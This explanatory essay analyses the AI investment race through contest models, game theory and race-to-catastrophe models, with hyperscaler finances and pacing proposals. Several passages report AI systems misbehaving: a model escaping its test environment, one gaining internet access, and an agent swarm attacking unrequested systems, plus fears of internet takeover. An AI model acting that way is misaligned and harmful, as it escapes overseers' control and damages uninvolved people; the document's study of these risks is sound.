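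Meta's plan to prepare sites for 2028 and choose the servers later is a good answer to this, because an empty building loses little value in two years. But Meta is still buying large numbers of servers for 2026 and 2027. And the more it delays buying servers, the less capacity it will have to train models if superintelligence comes early.

### Amodei's reason for buying less

Zuckerberg was speaking for a company that could survive being wrong. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were more exposed because their fundraising depended partly on economic conditions "out of their control", as Lazarus quotes him.

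Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees about his own company. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic did not buy far more compute if it believed its own forecasts. Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within a year or two. That is at least as early as the date Zuckerberg used to argue for building fast, but Amodei drew a different conclusion.

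Amodei starts from Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, Anthropic would have to order the compute for that revenue well in advance. But if it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. The $200 billion shortfall would be 20 times the revenue Anthropic had when it placed the order. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027.

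Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure when it would bring in money. He thought large revenues might follow the breakthrough by one year, two, or conceivably five, because customers take time to adopt new tools and new drugs still have to go through trials. Zuckerberg's example leaves out this delay. A company could build for superintelligence to arrive in year three, be right about the date, and still go bankrupt because customers did not start paying until year five. Patel replied that such an AI could earn money without waiting for customers, for example by starting its own companies, but Amodei expected those companies to need time too.

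The critical-fractile rule also handles bankruptcy poorly, because it averages good and bad outcomes and a bankrupt company can't make up the loss later. Anthropic therefore has to keep any surplus compute small enough to pay for, however large the possible gains from buying more. Amodei accepted that this might leave it with too little compute to meet demand.

Amodei's caution was relative, since he also said that Anthropic was buying nearly as much as the biggest companies. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Klein quotes, lists "constraints on available compute" among the reasons to develop its own data centres and describes its existing commitments as "substantial". Under Amodei's argument, the limit on how much a company should spend rises with its revenue.

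### Whether Alphabet and Meta can absorb the loss

Alphabet and Meta are far safer than Anthropic, but they have less spare cash than when their chief executives made the argument. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut). Over the year to September the four hyperscalers had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

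Some of Alphabet's deficit had other causes. Rijo found that the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the third quarter, without which the deficit would have been $3.9 billion. It also paid for inventory to build AI systems for customers. The deficit means only that Alphabet invested more than the roughly $42 billion its operations brought in during the quarter.

The $924 billion of purchase commitments are a greater constraint, because they limit how quickly Alphabet can stop spending. They equal about five and a half years of operating cash flow at the latest rate. Some are for electricity and video rights, which Alphabet would need anyway, and the payments are spread over many years. Alphabet also has signed customer contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue. One of them, worth $16.8 billion, is with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. The Bank of England worries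 about this kind of circular arrangement, since orders are less reassuring when the supplier has a stake in the customer.

Meta spent almost all the cash its business produced in the second quarter of 2026. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that free cash flow fell to $784 million, from $8.55 billion a year earlier. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion and bought back no shares. At the end of June it had $83.7 billion of debt, but also $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities.

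These companies could survive Zuckerberg's $200 billion mistake. It would equal about 15 months of operating profit at Alphabet and a little over two and a half years at Meta. Lenders seem to agree. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, and the interest rate on Meta's 30-year bonds was less than one percentage point above the US government's, according to the business school magazine IESE Insight. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said in October 2026 that the big hyperscalers had entered the boom with plenty of cash. They did, but several more years of spending at this rate would leave them with much less protection.

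Share prices are poor evidence of overbuilding. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on its October results, but search had grown more slowly than analysts expected and the company had an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments. The analyst Luke Lango blamed the use of shareholders' money to fund the buildout, which he called a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. Meta's July results, which also disappointed investors, included $2.4 billion of legal charges. Share prices reflect investors' earlier expectations and their views on interest rates and competition, as well as whether the data centres will be profitable.

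### Who pays for a mistake

Shareholders would lose first, including the buyers of Alphabet's new shares, whose money funds spending that the company once would have covered from its own profits. Lenders would lose next. In *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026), an article about Bailey's warnings, Dina reports that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI debt by the start of October. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these arrangements run through separate companies that a hyperscaler backs with leases or guarantees, so it is hard to tell in advance who would bear a loss.

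Suppliers and their home countries are exposed too. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year before, thanks largely to AI, 凤凰网 reports. The IMF has modelled a slump in which investors lose faith in AI profits. The slump would leave the world economy 1.1% smaller by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). At the world economy's present size, 1.1% is more than $1 trillion a year.

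Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars covers only Meta's share of such a loss. A company that compares only its own costs will build more than it would if it also had to pay for the damage to others. But the spending also benefits people outside the companies. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast to 3.1% largely because of AI investment. The benefits to others might outweigh the harm, but Meta has no particular reason to build the amount that best balances the two.

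Founder control could make overbuilding more likely. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half of the votes at Alphabet, so other shareholders can do little to stop the spending. But the founders' own large stakes would lose billions of dollars if the spending failed. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder with that much voting power, and Amazon is spending more than anyone. Executives' incentives are a more plausible influence at all four companies. A chief executive will probably lose the job for missing AI while rivals succeed, but can blame the market after overbuilding along with everyone else.

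## What happens when every rival reasons this way

Pichai and Zuckerberg each compared the losses their own company might suffer and took their rivals' plans as given. But a company is late only relative to its rivals. When Amazon builds more, Meta has more to lose by building less, and if Meta then builds more, Amazon faces the same pressure. In this race dynamic, fear of falling behind pushes each company to move faster than it would choose to alone. The asymmetry argument could therefore be right for every company that uses it and still leave all of them worse off.

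### How spending feeds on itself

Economists study this problem with contest models, in which companies spend money to win a share of a prize. In the version Gordon Tullock made famous, a company's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion, and company A expects its only rival, B, to spend $40 billion. A makes the most profit by spending $160 billion. B's best reply is then $240 billion, A's best reply to that is almost $250 billion, and spending settles at $250 billion each. Each company gets half the prize, as it would have if both had spent $40 billion. With four companies instead of two, total spending rises from $500 billion to $750 billion.

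The feedback has a limit. If B spent $640 billion, A would do best to go back to $160 billion, because it would gain so little from each extra dollar.

A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, applies contest theory to the AI boom. *The AI investment race* (2026) models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market, and concludes that companies invest more than the benefit to society justifies. According to DIGITIMES's *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, they build roughly 50% more computing capacity than is efficient. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS also warns in its annual report that as competition drives up spending, the industry's total payoff after investment costs falls and could become negative.

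How much companies waste in such a contest depends on how much of the prize they take from each other. The three big cloud businesses took little from each other in 2025 and 2026, since all of them grew faster at once. Their owners also raised their spending forecasts together in response to the same surge in demand, though this can look like rivals reacting to each other. Customers would benefit from an overbuild that made compute cheap, and if the hyperscalers agreed to build less, those customers could reasonably call it a cartel. Shareholders would bear most of the loss from wasted servers, so the public's case against the race rests mainly on financial instability and dangerous AI.

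### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Suppose two companies can each restrain their AI spending or accelerate it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A accelerates | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains, A gets 12 by accelerating and 10 by restraining. If B accelerates, A gets 4 by accelerating and 1 by restraining. A should accelerate either way, and so should B. They end up with 4 each, though they would have had 10 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain doesn't help, because each company would do better by breaking it.

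If the 12 were an 8, perhaps because a company that races ahead alone runs into dangers or costs, a company should still accelerate if it expects its rival to, but should restrain if it expects its rival to restrain. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these payoffs, a company should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so.

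Companies can't easily build trust by talking, because even one that secretly plans to accelerate benefits from promising restraint. It gets 8 if its rival restrains and only 4 if the rival accelerates. The more a company fears being late, the more trust it needs before it restrains. If being left behind gives it −5 instead of 1, restraint is the better choice only when its rival is at least about 82% likely to restrain.

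Eiswert, an investor at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, describes a prisoner's dilemma when he calls aggressive investment "the dominant strategy regardless of competitor behavior". He reasons that a company that pulls back while its rivals accelerate could lose its position, which is true in both games. To show that investment is dominant, he would also need to show that a company gains by accelerating when its rivals hold back.

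*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how market share responds to the quality of AI models. By its estimate, a developer with 27% of the market would rise to 46% if its model became moderately better than its rivals', and fall to 14% if it became moderately worse. Since the gain from leading is larger than the loss from lagging, developers would rather jump ahead or fall behind than keep pace. The calculation leaves out any danger from the models.

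Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has described preferences closer to those in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knew its rivals would pause would carry on. Amodei agreed with Hassabis, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. It is also easier to support a general pause in public than to keep to one in private.

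A prisoner's dilemma is more likely if the winner takes most of the market, because a company then gains more by accelerating alone and loses more by being left behind. Such a market may also leave no chance to retaliate. When the same two companies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. With the payoffs in the table, that threat is enough to keep both restrained if they value each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. A race to superintelligence might have only one round, but cloud computing looks like a game with many, because Amazon lost ground in 2025 and was growing much faster a year later.

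### When the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-round race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

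A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous, so the team keeps cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If the result is above 1, it chooses full safety.

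The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Disaster is also more likely when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. Extra teams make the race safer, however, if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and extra teams make them less likely to win.

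When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. The leader would therefore become more careful if spending widened its lead, and less careful if the runner-up spent to catch up. If everyone spends more and the gaps stay the same, the leader's safety level does not change.

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and see each other do it. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

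If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, both racing and "pacing" (waiting for safety research to keep up) are stable, as in the stag hunt. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In that case, the leading company can protect its profits by pausing, since its rival adds no danger until it catches up.

The risk has to be large before companies want to slow down for their own sake. Suppose profits grow 20% a year when both companies race, and safety research can keep up with half their top speed. Slowing to that speed would halve their profit growth to 10% a year. If they start level with safety research, they earn more by slowing down together only when racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Below that, both prefer to race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public might want them to slow down at a far lower risk, but the companies in the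 model count only their own profits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. If the winner gains a large advantage, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen when each player is sure that its rival will go ahead. The catastrophe would then strike a player even if it held back, so its size is no reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can avoid this outcome because each can see when the other pauses and respond to it.

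### From spending to danger

Companies can also use more compute for safety research, testing and monitoring, so having more doesn't necessarily make them less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. Dividing the same resources among more companies raises the risk in the model because the companies put more into speed.

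Critics worry more about what competition does to testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed part of the change to more efficient, automated tests. Its safety rules, revised that month, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

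Heavy capex could add to the pressure to release models early, because chips lose value even when idle. A company with $100 billion of chips that last five years loses about $1.7 billion for each month they sit unused, though it can avoid much of that loss during a delay by using them for existing products or safety work. The money already spent is no reason to release early, since the company can't get it back either way. The hope of future profit is probably a stronger pressure. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay.

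OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that a leading company will accept some delay. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment and that OpenAI had moved resources to safety. A research model then gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

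Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are only modest evidence of care under competition. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a launch. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model's planned October release was dropped because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so this is evidence that a company will accept weeks of delay. It is still unknown whether it would accept a year's delay while its rivals carried on.

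### The same argument for caution

Once a company counts harm to the public as well as its own losses, it has to weigh the harm from delaying AI against the harm that careless development could do. It may then find that too little care does more harm than too much.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, applies this reasoning to safety law in almost the same words that Pichai used about investment. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that any first attempt is bound to have flaws, but "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, and says companies should slow down if they can't otherwise meet a safety standard.

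In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the argument about the speed of development. In the incident that led to OpenAI's August pause, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is at least as much as Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend, and the loss would fall largely on people with no stake in the company responsible. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He accepts that delay can also do harm, since his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

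This argument depends on probabilities as much as Zuckerberg's does. If a year's delay costs the public $500 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would cost $20 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points. Caution is easier to reverse than early building, because developers can speed up again after a pause but nobody can undo a catastrophe. However, a pause also does permanent harm if people die waiting for a cure.

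A common reply is that careful developers have to stay at the front. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" to be effective, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei says that if companies like his did not build AI, authoritarian powers might control it. But any developer can believe it is the careful one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a careful company's contribution to safety has to outweigh the effect of its presence in speeding up the competition.

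Others say that competition spreads power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) lists this among competition's benefits. Zuckerberg argued against directing superintelligence centrally in 2025 and discussed the concentration of power in an August 2026 essay. The argument is a serious objection to merging the teams, one of Armstrong and colleagues' remedies, because a merger would leave powerful AI in fewer hands. But it fits poorly with Zuckerberg's view that the best company in each field will take much of the value, since such a race could concentrate power. It fits better with Jassy's forecast of six to eight good models.

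### What could change the incentives

In the original two-company game, a regulator could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by charging between 2 and 3 for accelerating, since a company that accelerated alone would then get less than 10. With a charge above 3, each company would do best to show restraint whatever the other did. If the game were already a stag hunt, reliable information about the rival could be enough for both companies to show restraint without a regulator.

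Amodei's plan starts with information, and Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Fudenberg and Koh's work supports this, because hidden progress gives a company time to build a lead before its rival can react. But they also find in *Racing to Ruin* that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, since each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about information on capabilities, so evaluators could avoid some of that danger by confirming that a company is keeping to its limits without revealing how strong its models are.

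OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, with developers proving that their safeguards work before they pass each threshold. OpenAI hasn't yet specified where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Without those details, a company can't tell whether a rival is complying.

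The companies also have an interest in where the limits fall. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow. A freeze would protect its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the company behind keeps racing until it catches up, which a leader may be less willing to accept. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, and that checking compliance abroad would be even harder.

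These proposals would slow the development of AI models without limiting capex. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed pacing in September 2026, yet a month later Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend more in 2027. The two positions are compatible because a company that delays its next model can still sell computing to customers. But if shared limits delayed superintelligence by several years, Zuckerberg would have less reason to build for the earliest date it might arrive.
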